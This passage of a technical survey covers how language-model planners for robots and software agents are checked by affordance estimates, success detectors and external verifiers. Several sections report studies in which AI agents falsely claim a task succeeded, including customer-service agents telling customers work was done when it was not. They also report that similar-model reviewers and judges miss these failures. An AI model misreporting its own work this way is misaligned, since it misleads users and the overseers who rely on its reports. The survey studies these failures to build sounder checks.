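# Checking language-model planners against the world: affordances, success detectors and external verifiers

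## Why a planner's own prediction of success is not enough

A language-model planner is a large language model that chooses actions for a robot or a software agent. Given a goal in ordinary language, it writes the next action or a whole sequence of actions for other programs to carry out. Engineers use language models for this because their training text describes how people do many everyday things, so a planner can propose sensible steps for a task that nobody programmed in advance. The planner can also estimate whether those steps will work on a particular robot in a particular room, and afterwards whether they did, but in experiments with robots, games and software these estimates have repeatedly been biased towards success. Researchers have therefore moved the judgment to components outside the planner. Some of these learn from the robot's own attempts, some use a camera to check the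 result, and some compare the plan with written rules.

### One household task

Suppose a one-armed robot on wheels is in a kitchen, and its owner asks it to take the mug from the living-room table and put it on the kitchen shelf. The planner writes four steps: go to the table, grab the mug, go to the shelf, place the mug on the middle board. Each step names a *skill*, a short behaviour the robot can perform on command. A separate trained controller, called a *policy*, turns camera images and joint readings into movements.

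To put "place" after "grab", the planner needs to predict that grabbing will move the mug from the table to the gripper. A model that predicts the results of an action is a *world model*. It can be a separate program or whatever regularities the language model learned in training. Each skill also has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can carry it out. Grabbing requires an empty gripper and a mug within reach, and placing requires an object in the gripper and a free spot on the shelf. In *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), a benchmark of long household tasks, an agent could not slice bread because the bread was not resting on a surface.

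A *domain model* is a written list of the actions, with what each requires and what each changes. Planning researchers usually write it in PDDL, the standard formal planning language. A *verifier* is a program that checks a plan or an action against such rules. For the mug, it would start from the known state of the house, test the preconditions of the first step, apply that step's changes and go on to the next. If the planner had left out the grab, the verifier would stop at the last step and report that it breaks a rule because the gripper is empty. *Back-prompting* means sending that error to the language model and asking for a new plan. A *critic* is any component that judges a proposed plan, whether a verifier or another model.

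Checks are sometimes wrong too. In a *missed failure*, which some robotics papers call a false positive, the check reports success even though the mug has slipped off the shelf. The robot carries on, and later steps rely on a mug that is not there. *When Robots Do the Chores* describes an agent that put a book in the wrong place and continued without registering the mistake. In a *false alarm*, the mug is on the shelf, but the check reports failure because the arm hides the mug from the camera. The robot then looks for the mug on the table, where it no longer is.

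Plain accuracy hides the difference between these errors when most actions succeed. If 90 of 100 actions worked, a check that always answers "success" is right 90% of the time, but it is useless because it never recognises a failure. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures recognised and the share of successes recognised. For this check it is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as chance.

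### Can it work, did it work, is the plan valid?

Whether the robot can grab this mug from where it stands depends on the reach of its arm, the shape of its gripper and the quality of its policy. An *affordance* is what a given robot can do in a given situation, expressed here as the probability that a skill will succeed. The robot's record of past attempts can supply that number. Let the reward for an attempt be 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails. A *value function* is a learned estimate of future reward, so for a situation *s*, with no discount for later rewards,

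V(s) = 1 × P(success | s) + 0 × P(failure | s) = P(success | s).

SayCan, a Google system from 2022, weights a language model's suggestions by the estimated chance that the robot will succeed at each one. This estimate is made before the robot moves, so it cannot reflect what happens afterwards, such as a mug slipping.

Finding out whether the grab worked requires looking at the result. A *success detector* does this and returns a verdict. Many detectors are now *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images or video and text as input and answer in text. Such a model might be given a photograph of the shelf and asked whether the mug is on it. It has no basis for judging whether the shelf was the right place for the mug, or whether the next three steps can follow.

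The verifier checks whether the whole plan is valid. A plan can fail even if each step is feasible on its own. For example, a robot with one gripper cannot swap a mug and a cube without first putting one of them somewhere else. A *sound* verifier never accepts a plan that breaks its rules, and a *complete* system finds a valid plan whenever one exists. Soundness applies only to the rules someone has written, so if no rule mentions wet handles, a plan that makes the robot drop a wet mug passes.

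### Believed and actual success

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) measured how far a planner's account of its own work differs from what actually happened. They had four language models control a simulated robot in a two-room household, using tools to look around, move, grab and place objects. A failed grab or placement returned a failure message. The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. Only if that succeeded did the second task follow, which was to swap the mug and the cube. At the end, the model reported success or failure in a status field, and the researchers compared this "believed" success with the state of the simulated room.

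| Model | Shelf task: trials | Actual success | Swap task: trials | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

The researchers then drew up a confusion matrix for each model, which counts trials by reported and actual outcome. Claude 4 Sonnet had no failed trials, and every other model reported some of its failures as successes. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial, though its success rate on the swap task implies that about 75 failed. Over both tasks its reports were right 88% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was exactly 0.5.

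These are 2025 models, and two of them were compressed, which can make a model worse. The robot and the objects started from the same positions every time, so the hundreds of trials repeat one situation. Claude never failed the swap, but it had only 16 trials, and that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 17%.

The failures went unnoticed because no component compared the final state of the room with the request before the system recorded the report. The tools gave usable feedback at each step, and the models often recovered from a refused grab or an occupied shelf. But in some failed trials the model declared the task complete before starting it and took no action, even after ten prompts. The system also stored each report in a memory for later attempts, labelled with the model's own verdict, so errors could carry over into later trials. Qwen's success rate on the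 swap fell slightly as memories accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that the mislabelled ones were the cause. They recommend an external fact-checker.

Newer models show the same overconfidence on other kinds of tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second agent, built on the same model, reviewed each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

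The estimates also hardly separated good patches from bad ones, so subtracting 40 points to correct for inflation would not be enough. A standard measure of this separation, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 equal to chance. The three models reached 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Estimates made before any code existed did slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, though the differences are within statistical noise. In one task, the estimate rose from 45% beforehand to 82% once the reviewing agent saw a plausible-looking patch that turned out to fail.

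How often models wrongly report success depends heavily on the situation. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on tool failures that were plainly visible to them, and 22.8% of the responses still reported success. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85% in forced-choice scenarios and near zero with neutral prompts. So models can report failure accurately, but a change of prompt can stop them from doing so. Developers now track the problem themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards (the safety documents released with the models) include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

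### Plans that succeed only inside the model

A planner can also try out plans before acting by using a language model as its world model. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect together. A rules engine computes the next board exactly, so the researchers could run the same orders in the language model and in the real game.

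An existing policy, trained to imitate human players, chose the orders for one player, the agent. The agent succeeded if it held at least as many centres after ten phases as at the start. Playing in the engine, it succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting boards. It then played from the same boards with a language model in place of the engine. The model received only the agent's orders, so to predict the next board it also had to predict what the other six players would do. Finally, the researchers replayed the agent's orders from the simulated game in the engine, against opponents who responded to the true board.

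| World model | Success inside the model | Same orders in the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% |

Some of the shortfall against 65.0% comes from the replay itself. The agent could not react because its orders were fixed in advance, and orders that were illegal on the true board had no effect. Even so, the larger Qwen model was too optimistic, predicting success for 83% of these plans when 42% succeeded.

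The errors came mostly from predicting the opponents' moves. When the researchers supplied every player's orders, the smaller Qwen model succeeded 55.8% of the time in its own predictions and 50.8% in the game engine, and GPT-6-Sol 41.0% and 41.4%. In single-step prediction, the larger Qwen model got the whole next board right 65.1% of the time with everyone's orders and 20.8% with only the agent's. In movement phases, where orders collide, no model given only the agent's orders beat a baseline that carries out those orders and leaves the other players' units in place. A robot in a kitchen has an easier prediction problem than a Diplomacy player as long as nobody else is moving things.

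In a further experiment, the agent drew several candidate sets of orders in each movement phase. The language model predicted the board after each, and the agent played the set with the best predicted result. As the number of candidates rose, up to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen set also rose, but the gain realised in the engine did not. When the same model was given the opponents' orders, using its predictions to choose among ten candidates worked almost as well as using the engine itself.

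### The optimiser's curse

If the predicted success of the chosen plan becomes more inflated as the number of candidates grows, the growth comes from choosing the candidate with the highest prediction. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it occurs even when each prediction is right on average. Constant optimism would raise every prediction by the same amount, however many candidates there were.

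Suppose a robot can grasp the mug in several ways, each with a true success rate of 60%. The planner's prediction for each grasp is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, independently of the others, and the robot chooses the grasp with the highest prediction. With one candidate, the prediction averages 60%, which matches the true rate. With two, the highest prediction is 80% unless both are 40%, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%. The average rises to 77.5% with four candidates and just under 80% with ten, but the robot still succeeds only 60% of the time.

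The general argument is short. Let μᵢ be the true value of candidate *i*, Xᵢ a prediction that equals μᵢ on average, and *k* the candidate with the highest prediction. Then

E[Xₖ] = E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ ≥ E[μₖ].

The first inequality holds because the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, and the second because no choice can be better than the best candidate. If all candidates are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is too high by about 0.56σ with two candidates, 1.54σ with ten and 2.07σ with 32.

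The curse can also lead the planner to choose a worse action, as well as overestimate its chance of success. Suppose a robot knows one grasp well and correctly predicts that it succeeds 70% of the time. It can also choose from three unfamiliar grasps that each succeed 50% of the time, but its prediction for each is independently either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. In seven cases out of eight, at least one unfamiliar grasp is rated 80%, so the planner picks it over the familiar one. On average, the planner predicts a success rate of about 79% for the grasp it picks but achieves only 52.5%, less than the 70% it would get if it had only the familiar grasp. Searching through more options with the same noisy predictor makes this worse.

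Discounting the winner's score corrects the predicted success rate but doesn't help choose a grasp. A second measurement helps with both if its errors are independent of the first measurement's errors. In the example with equal grasps, a new estimate of the winner averages 60%, because the errors that helped it win don't carry over to the new estimate.

### Why a similar model is a weak second check

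Suppose two checks each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, a failure gets past both in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the figure for a miss rate *p* is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

which comes to 12% for ρ = 0.5 and the full 20% for ρ = 1. In that last case the second check costs money and catches nothing.

Language models learn from much the same text, and many agent systems use one base model for both the planner and its reviewer. Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent judgments either. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, models from three companies forecast whether each task would pass or fail before any work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. The models also overrated patches in every pairing of reviewer and patch writer, and favouritism towards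 their own work does not explain this. GPT-5.2-Codex scored its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT's patches to its own.

Telling the three reviewing agents to look for bugs made them agree less often. They agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches alike, and statistically rescaling the original scores worked better. For Gemini and Claude, scores fell more for bad patches than for good ones, as they should in a useful check, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Each review with this instruction cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

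Two models can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. In 616, the agent told the customer that the job was done when the database showed otherwise. Advani asked five language models to judge transcripts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification in the prompt. Confident closing words raised the judges' scores whether or not the agent had done the job. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on conversations with known outcomes, reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. On a second benchmark, where the labels did not depend on the agents' wording, a similar classifier that used the sequence of software calls reached 0.95, while the best judge reached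 0.54.

Unlike the judges, the classifiers had been trained on what had actually happened. An agent may also make fewer false claims of success when someone else can check the facts. In the airline and retail conversations, 45% and 47% of failures, respectively, ended in a false claim of success. The share was 3% in the telecom conversations, where a simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, and Advani wants evidence from more settings with independent checking before attributing the lower share to it.

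## SayCan: weighting suggestions by what the robot can do

Like Advani's classifiers, SayCan draws on a record of what happened, but it uses that record before the robot acts. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) paired a language model with value functions trained on a robot's successes and failures. In the paper's motivating example, someone asks for help with a spilled drink. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that cannot operate one. The robot in the paper had a wheeled base, one arm and a two-fingered gripper, and worked in an office kitchen.

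### The algorithm

A language model assigns a probability to any text that might come next, so it can rate a fixed list of options as well as write freely. SayCan uses it for rating. Each skill has a short description, such as "find a sponge", and the model scores each description as the next step of a plan. The planner therefore cannot name a skill that the robot lacks. The main experiments used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The loop runs as follows:

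1. The language model scores every skill description, given the instruction and the steps chosen so far.
2. An affordance function scores every skill in the current situation.
3. SayCan multiplies the two scores for each skill.
4. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
5. SayCan adds that skill's description to the prompt and returns to step 1, until the winning option is "done".

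The prompt begins with 17 example instructions and their matching plans. In a text-only test without any examples, 10% of the plans were correct and ended properly, largely because the model rarely chose "done". With all 17 examples, the figure was 88%.

The multiplication follows from a short argument. Let *i* be the instruction, *s* the current state of the robot and the room, and ℓ the description of a skill. SayCan needs the probability that running the skill makes progress on the instruction, which depends on whether the skill succeeds:

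P(progress) = P(success | s, ℓ) × P(progress | success) + P(failure | s, ℓ) × P(progress | failure).

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with probability P(ℓ | i), the language model's score for its description. That leaves

P(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ P(success | s, ℓ) × P(ℓ | i).

Both assumptions are rough. A failed attempt can do harm, but the formula treats knocking a glass off the counter the same as closing the gripper on air. The language model's score depends on how natural a phrase sounds as well as how useful the action is. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelling, or "a" where "an" belongs, can distort the scores.

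Suppose the user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot stands at a table with a cola can on it and no sponge in view. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Pick up the cola can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
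| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

If the robot used only the language score, it would try to pick up a sponge that is not there. The low affordance rules this out, so the robot chooses "find a sponge" instead. Picking up the cola can is easy, but the language model gives it a low score because it doesn't help much with a spill. Once the robot has reached the sponge, the affordance of picking it up might rise to 0.90, and the robot would choose that skill next.

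SayCan's choices depend only on the order of the products, so they would stay the same if all the affordances were too high by the same factor. They are much more sensitive to a single skill whose value is too high compared with the others.

### Where the affordances came from

In principle, every skill has a learned value function. In the kitchen experiments, only "pick up" did. The raw values for picking did not behave like probabilities, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled them with limits that they found by trial:

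affordance = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), cut off at 0 and 1.

A raw value of 0.35 therefore became 0.5, and anything above 0.5 became 1. For "go to" and "find", the system already had the objects' locations and used a score based on distance, on a scale up to 100 metres. If the score falls evenly with distance, it hardly varies within one kitchen. "Put down" always received 1.0, on the assumption that the language model would place it after a pick. "Done" received 0.1, so that the loop would end when nothing else was feasible. Another rule stopped the robot from repeating a skill it had already completed, such as going to the table it was standing at.

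The value function for picking came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Three people watched a video of each attempt with its command, and the attempt earned a reward of 1 if two of them judged it a success. The reinforcement learning took place in a simulator, with software that made its images look more realistic. It began from simulated demonstrations and ran for about 100 hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips, while 3,000 worker processes collected attempts and another 3,000 computed the training targets.

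Ahn and colleagues used a different controller to move the real arm. They trained it to imitate people because they found that such policies succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning. Collecting the demonstrations took the most human labour. Over 11 months, operators with virtual-reality controllers steered ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, which added 12,000 successful episodes to the training data. Between April 2021 and publication, the team evaluated 366 versions of its models on real robots.

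SayCan's affordance for picking estimated, mostly from simulated experience, how well one controller would do, but a different controller did the picking. The estimate was therefore not a measured success rate for the controller in use. It could still distinguish a can within reach from an empty counter, because both controllers had trained on the same skills.

### The kitchen experiment

The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions in two places: a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and a real office kitchen. For planning success, at least two of three raters had to agree that the chosen skills could fulfil the instruction. For execution success, two of three had to agree that the robot had fulfilled it. To see what the value functions contributed, the researchers also let the language model choose alone. These are the results from the mock kitchen:

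| Type of instruction | Number | Planning | Planning without value functions | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Indirect nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 47% |
| Indirect verbs ("restock the chips") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 87% |
| Depends on the robot's state | 11 | 64% | 18% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced requests | 15 | 87% | 67% | 87% |
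| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

The value functions raised the number of correct plans from 68 to 85, and five of the 17 additional plans came from the 11 instructions that depend on the robot's state. For example, a user might ask the robot to put a cola can on the far counter when the robot is beside the user, at the table, or at the table with the can already in its hand. The wording is the same in each case, so a language model given only the request cannot determine which step comes next. When the request spelled out the steps, the value functions made no difference.

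The benefit looks smaller in a second comparison, where the language model wrote its plan freely and software matched each step to the most similar skill description. Without any affordances, this version planned correctly 74% of the time, ten points below SayCan. With 101 instructions, that gap could be chance. Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that grounding "nearly doubles" performance over ungrounded baselines, but in these planning figures it instead roughly halves the share of wrong plans, from 33% to 16%, and only against the weaker baseline.

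The researchers attributed 65% of the remaining planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. On long tasks, the language model's usual error was stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Prompting it to write an explanation before choosing helped with negation even in 2022, and language models have improved greatly since.

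A better language model did not help when the affordances were wrong. SayCan planned correctly on 84% of all instructions with PaLM and 70% with FLAN, an older and smaller model. But both versions scored 64% on instructions that depend on the robot's state, and Ahn and colleagues attribute most of those failures to wrong affordances.

### High values before failed actions

In the real kitchen, SayCan's planning success fell only slightly, from 84% to 81%, but execution fell from 74% to 60%. The gap was widest for instructions that spelled out the steps, where the plans were right 93% of the time in both kitchens but execution dropped from 87% to 47%. The system could still choose the right skill in a new room, but the policy often failed to carry it out.

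The same problem is clearer with drawers. Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills with a simple affordance rule that treated every drawer skill as possible if the robot was next to the drawer. All the plans for 21 requests were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them. It often did not open the drawer far enough to put anything in, or did not close it fully. The rule gave the same score before successes and failures, so it could not help the planner avoid the failures.

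SayCan also doesn't detect a slip that happens after it estimates affordances. Suppose the sponge from the earlier example slips out of the gripper. SayCan still adds "pick up the sponge" to the prompt, because it records which skills the robot has run, not what they achieved. The prompt then implies that the robot has the sponge, so the language model scores "bring it to you" highly. That skill's affordance score, which depends on distance, is also high. SayCan next selects "put down the sponge", which has a fixed affordance score of 1.0, and then "done". It has followed its algorithm at every step, but the robot hasn't delivered the sponge.

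If the sponge is still on the counter after a failed grasp, the value function might rate another grasp highly. But the language model gives a low score to repeating a step that the prompt lists as finished, so the product of the two scores stays low. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high value. Its successor, Inner Monologue, returns the outcome of each skill to the planner, and it did better than SayCan when experimenters deliberately disturbed the robot.

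Value functions can also be wrong about situations unlike those in their training. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of placing a dish on a table when the robot is not holding one. A value function that has never trained on this situation may give it a high score. Because a planner searches for the highest score, it is likely to find such errors, as with the optimiser's curse. *Text2Motion* trains several copies of each value function and rejects a skill when the copies disagree by more than a set amount. This catches an error only if the copies make different mistakes.

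### Good first steps that block later ones

Even with perfect values for every skill, SayCan could choose badly, because it considers one step at a time. Suppose a box is out of the robot's reach and the robot has a hook to pull it closer. It can grasp the hook in the middle, which works 95% of the time, or near the end, which works 80% of the time. From the middle, the hook is too short and the pull succeeds only 20% of the time. From the end, the pull succeeds 85% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that both steps succeed is

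middle: 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%; end: 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%.

A policy that has learned only to pick things up will tend to grasp an object by the middle. The affordance of 0.95 for the pick is accurate, and the problem appears only at the next step.

Text2Motion, developed at Stanford, plans the whole sequence before the robot moves. The language model first translates the instruction into conditions that a program can test, such as the red box being on the rack. It then proposes sequences of skills. For each sequence, learned models predict the state after every skill, and an optimiser adjusts the grasps, positions and distances together to maximise the product of the values:

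P(all steps succeed) ≈ Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H).

Here *Q* is the estimated probability that a skill succeeds when the robot carries it out in a particular way *a* from state *s*. If no proposed sequence reaches the goal, the system adds the best next skill to the plan, predicts the resulting state and prompts the language model for new sequences from that state.

Lin and colleagues compared Text2Motion with a version of SayCan that used the same skills and value functions. To save time, their version scored only the skills the language model proposed as most useful. The test had six tabletop tasks involving boxes, a rack and a hook, each in ten random arrangements. Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of cases, against 13% for the earlier planners. On the long tasks, the SayCan version never exceeded 20%, though it completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals. It could place several boxes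 correctly and still leave itself unable to finish.

In this comparison, the SayCan version had the advantage of choosing a new skill after every action and being able to retry a failed one, while Text2Motion kept its sequence of skills and only readjusted the movements. A version of Inner Monologue, which also plans step by step, received a written description of every new state but did only about as well as SayCan. By the time a description shows that the hook is too short, the robot has already grasped it in the wrong place.

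The tasks were designed to contain such dependencies, so the gap would be smaller in a kitchen where most errands involve fetching one thing at a time. Text2Motion also needs more information than SayCan, namely the position of every relevant object and a model of what each skill will do. Errors in those predictions carry over to later steps. The language models in these experiments date from 2022, and a current model might predict that the robot must grip a hook near its end, though it would still lack measurements of this robot's reach.

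Planning ahead also usually failed when feasibility was checked too late. In some tasks, the scene description did not show that a box was out of reach. When the language model wrote whole sequences and the optimiser tested them only afterwards, the system found no workable plan 80% of the time. Using the value functions while building the sequence produced a plan more than 90% of the time, although only 40% to 60% of the tasks then succeeded.

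### From choosing skills to training policies

Language models still direct robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR challenge, a competition with simulated household chores. A learned policy handles most of the tasks, but the entry sends 14 of them to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, which solved some tasks that the policy could not. In much recent work, value functions now help train the policy that carries out a skill, rather than helping a planner choose the next skill.

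The policy in these systems is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA with a value function that covers a whole task, such as making an espresso. Each time step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. For a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left, so it reflects speed as well as success and is no longer a probability.

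The training uses changes in this value. The *advantage* of an action compares the situation some steps later with the situation before it:

advantage = rewards in between + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the robot is about to grasp the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee, and the value function predicts 100 more steps. Ten steps later, the robot has a good grip and the prediction is 85, so the advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = +5. If the grip is crooked instead and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −10 − 150 + 100 = −60. (These numbers are also invented.) The system labels each action in the data positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The VLA trains on all the data with these labels. When it runs on the robot, it always receives the positive label, which steers it towards the better actions.

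In Physical Intelligence's portafilter example, the robot may fail to insert the part because of a mistake in how it grasped it. SayCan's value function for picking would count that grasp as a success, because picking ends when the object is in the gripper. A value function for the whole task can count the grasp as a mistake. This approach learns from practice on the task to address the same weakness that Text2Motion addresses by searching before each attempt.

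Training on the robot's own attempts and on human corrections more than doubled the hourly output of espresso drinks and folded varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. These gains come from the extra data and the value function together. In two experiments, the robots improved without human corrections. In the first, they folded T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of 300 attempts each raised hourly output by 50%. In the second, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

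The value function in this design has 670 million parameters, and the robot doesn't need it while working. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, states that the predicted values are "never queried at inference". Leaving out this step keeps the robot fast but removes the check that SayCan made before each skill. If someone asks for an object that the robot cannot reach, a policy trained this way may make a better attempt, but the planner has no separate estimate showing that the attempt will probably fail.

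Training a value function for a single difficult movement now takes much less robot data. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), also at Physical Intelligence, left a large VLA unchanged and trained two small networks on a compressed version of its internal representation. One network adjusts the VLA's movements, and the other, a value function for state and action, estimates how good the adjusted movement is. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. After 400 to 1,000 attempts (15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data), success at driving a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. On the hardest part of some tasks, the robot worked up to three times as fast.

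Those hours exclude the VLA's training and the 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations that the researchers collected for each task, so they are not directly comparable with SayCan's 11 months. The method also keeps the adjusted movements close to the VLA's original proposal. When Xu and colleagues removed this restriction, performance fell more than with any other change they tested. Without it, the search for a high value can lead to movements far from those in the value function's training data.

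Other researchers are trying to avoid training a new value function for each task. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general value function at Alibaba on more than 7,000 hours of robot, simulation and first-person human recordings. It predicts how many seconds remain until the goal is reached, and its training labels come from the recordings' timestamps. Policies trained on a real robot with RynnValue providing the reward succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the strongest alternative.

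A model that learns from timestamps can do well by working out the order of the frames and ignoring what happens in them, because in most recordings the goal gets closer with every frame. It would then keep predicting progress even after the robot dropped the object. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues sampled frames at irregular intervals, shuffled their order during training and kept the model from using its estimate for one frame to calculate the next.

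### Choosing between movements

A few recent systems use a value function while the robot is working to choose between movements rather than skills. The policy proposes several ways to continue, and the value function picks one. Using RynnValue this way raised an unchanged policy's success rate from 67.5% to 80%. Choosing among proposals can improve a grasp, but the system must pick one even if all of them will fail. A planner would need an absolute estimate to determine when to do something else.

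The gains also vary by task. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) tested value-guided selection on simulated tasks and found benefits ranging from large to none. On one set of 300 episodes, the policy succeeded 26.7% of the time with its default choice of movement and 44.3% with value guidance. Picking among the proposals at random already gave about 34%, so part of the gain came from trying something other than the default. On a drawer task, value guidance gained less than one percentage point over the default. Episodes with value guidance took more than twenty times as long as those with the default choice, and even on the most favourable task, each additional success over random picking took about 39 minutes of computing.

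A value function can also make a working policy worse. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) reports that guidance raised success by 25 points over three tasks, while pushing the movements in random directions lowered it by 13. On two of those tasks, guidance from a value function without camera images lowered success by 21 points relative to the unguided policy, and guidance from one without the robot's joint and gripper readings lowered it by 17.5. Each figure rests on 40 episodes per task, but the drops are large.

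*RetraQ* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on plugging in a phone charger, which its original policy managed in 55% of 60 trials. Guidance from two separately trained value functions raised the success rate to 76.7% with one and 73.3% with the other, but only the larger gain was statistically significant. The researchers then trained new policies to produce the corrected movements directly, so that the robot would not need guidance while working. Training on corrections from their own method gave 60% success, about the same as the original policy, while training on a competing method's corrections gave 0%, with the robot repeatedly hitting the table.

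## Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

SayCan's prompt lists the skills that the robot has run but not their results. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds the results. After each skill, other components write a short description of what happened, and the language model uses it to choose the next skill. It can then repeat a failed step or change the plan. This requires no further training, only a prompt with example plans that include such descriptions.

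Some notes come from a success detector and indicate whether the last skill worked. Others describe the scene by listing the objects in view or the completed parts of the task. In a smaller demonstration, the planner could also generate questions for a person to answer, such as which drink they wanted. In the kitchen experiments, SayCan's value functions still weighted the language model's suggestions, but the prompt did not include the functions' values.

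### A failed grasp, from detection to recovery

One of the example plans in the kitchen prompt is for fetching a sponge from the counter and putting it in the sink. On the robot, such a plan would run like this:

1. The robot finds the sponge, and the planner chooses "pick up the sponge". The gripper closes but misses.
2. The success detector receives the camera image from before the skill, the image from after it and the name of the skill. It estimates a low probability of success, so the software writes "success: no" after that step in the prompt.
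3. The object list adds "scene: sponge", because the sponge is still in view.
4. The language model now has to continue a plan in which the grasp has failed and the sponge is within sight. It gives a high score to "pick up the sponge", and so does the value function, so the robot tries again.
5. In the example, the second grasp fails too and the third works. No failure note follows the third attempt, and the planner moves on to "go to the sink".

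The object list is more useful when a retry is pointless. In another example plan, someone asks for a fruit and the robot goes to pick up an orange, but the list shows only an apple and a can of Red Bull. The planner then switches to the apple. If the feedback had been only "no", the planner would have had no reason to give up on the orange.

The kitchen's success detector combined two models built on CLIP, a network that relates images to text. Huang and colleagues trained both on recordings of demonstrations and of the robot's own attempts. The first model used two images and the name of the intended skill to estimate the probability that the skill had succeeded. The second used only the images and ranked all the robot's skills by how well they matched the change between them. The detector reported success only if the first model's estimate passed a threshold and the second model ranked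 the intended skill first. If the robot had picked up an apple instead of a cola can, for example, the second model could rank a different skill first even if the first model's estimate passed the threshold. The researchers added the second model to reduce missed failures, but the rule also causes more false alarms, since either model can block a correct verdict of success.

### The simulated tabletop

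The first experiment used a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls. Scripts generated all the feedback from the objects' true positions in the simulator. The researchers added random noise to the camera images and the arm's movements so that actions would sometimes fail. They ran each of eight tasks 50 times.

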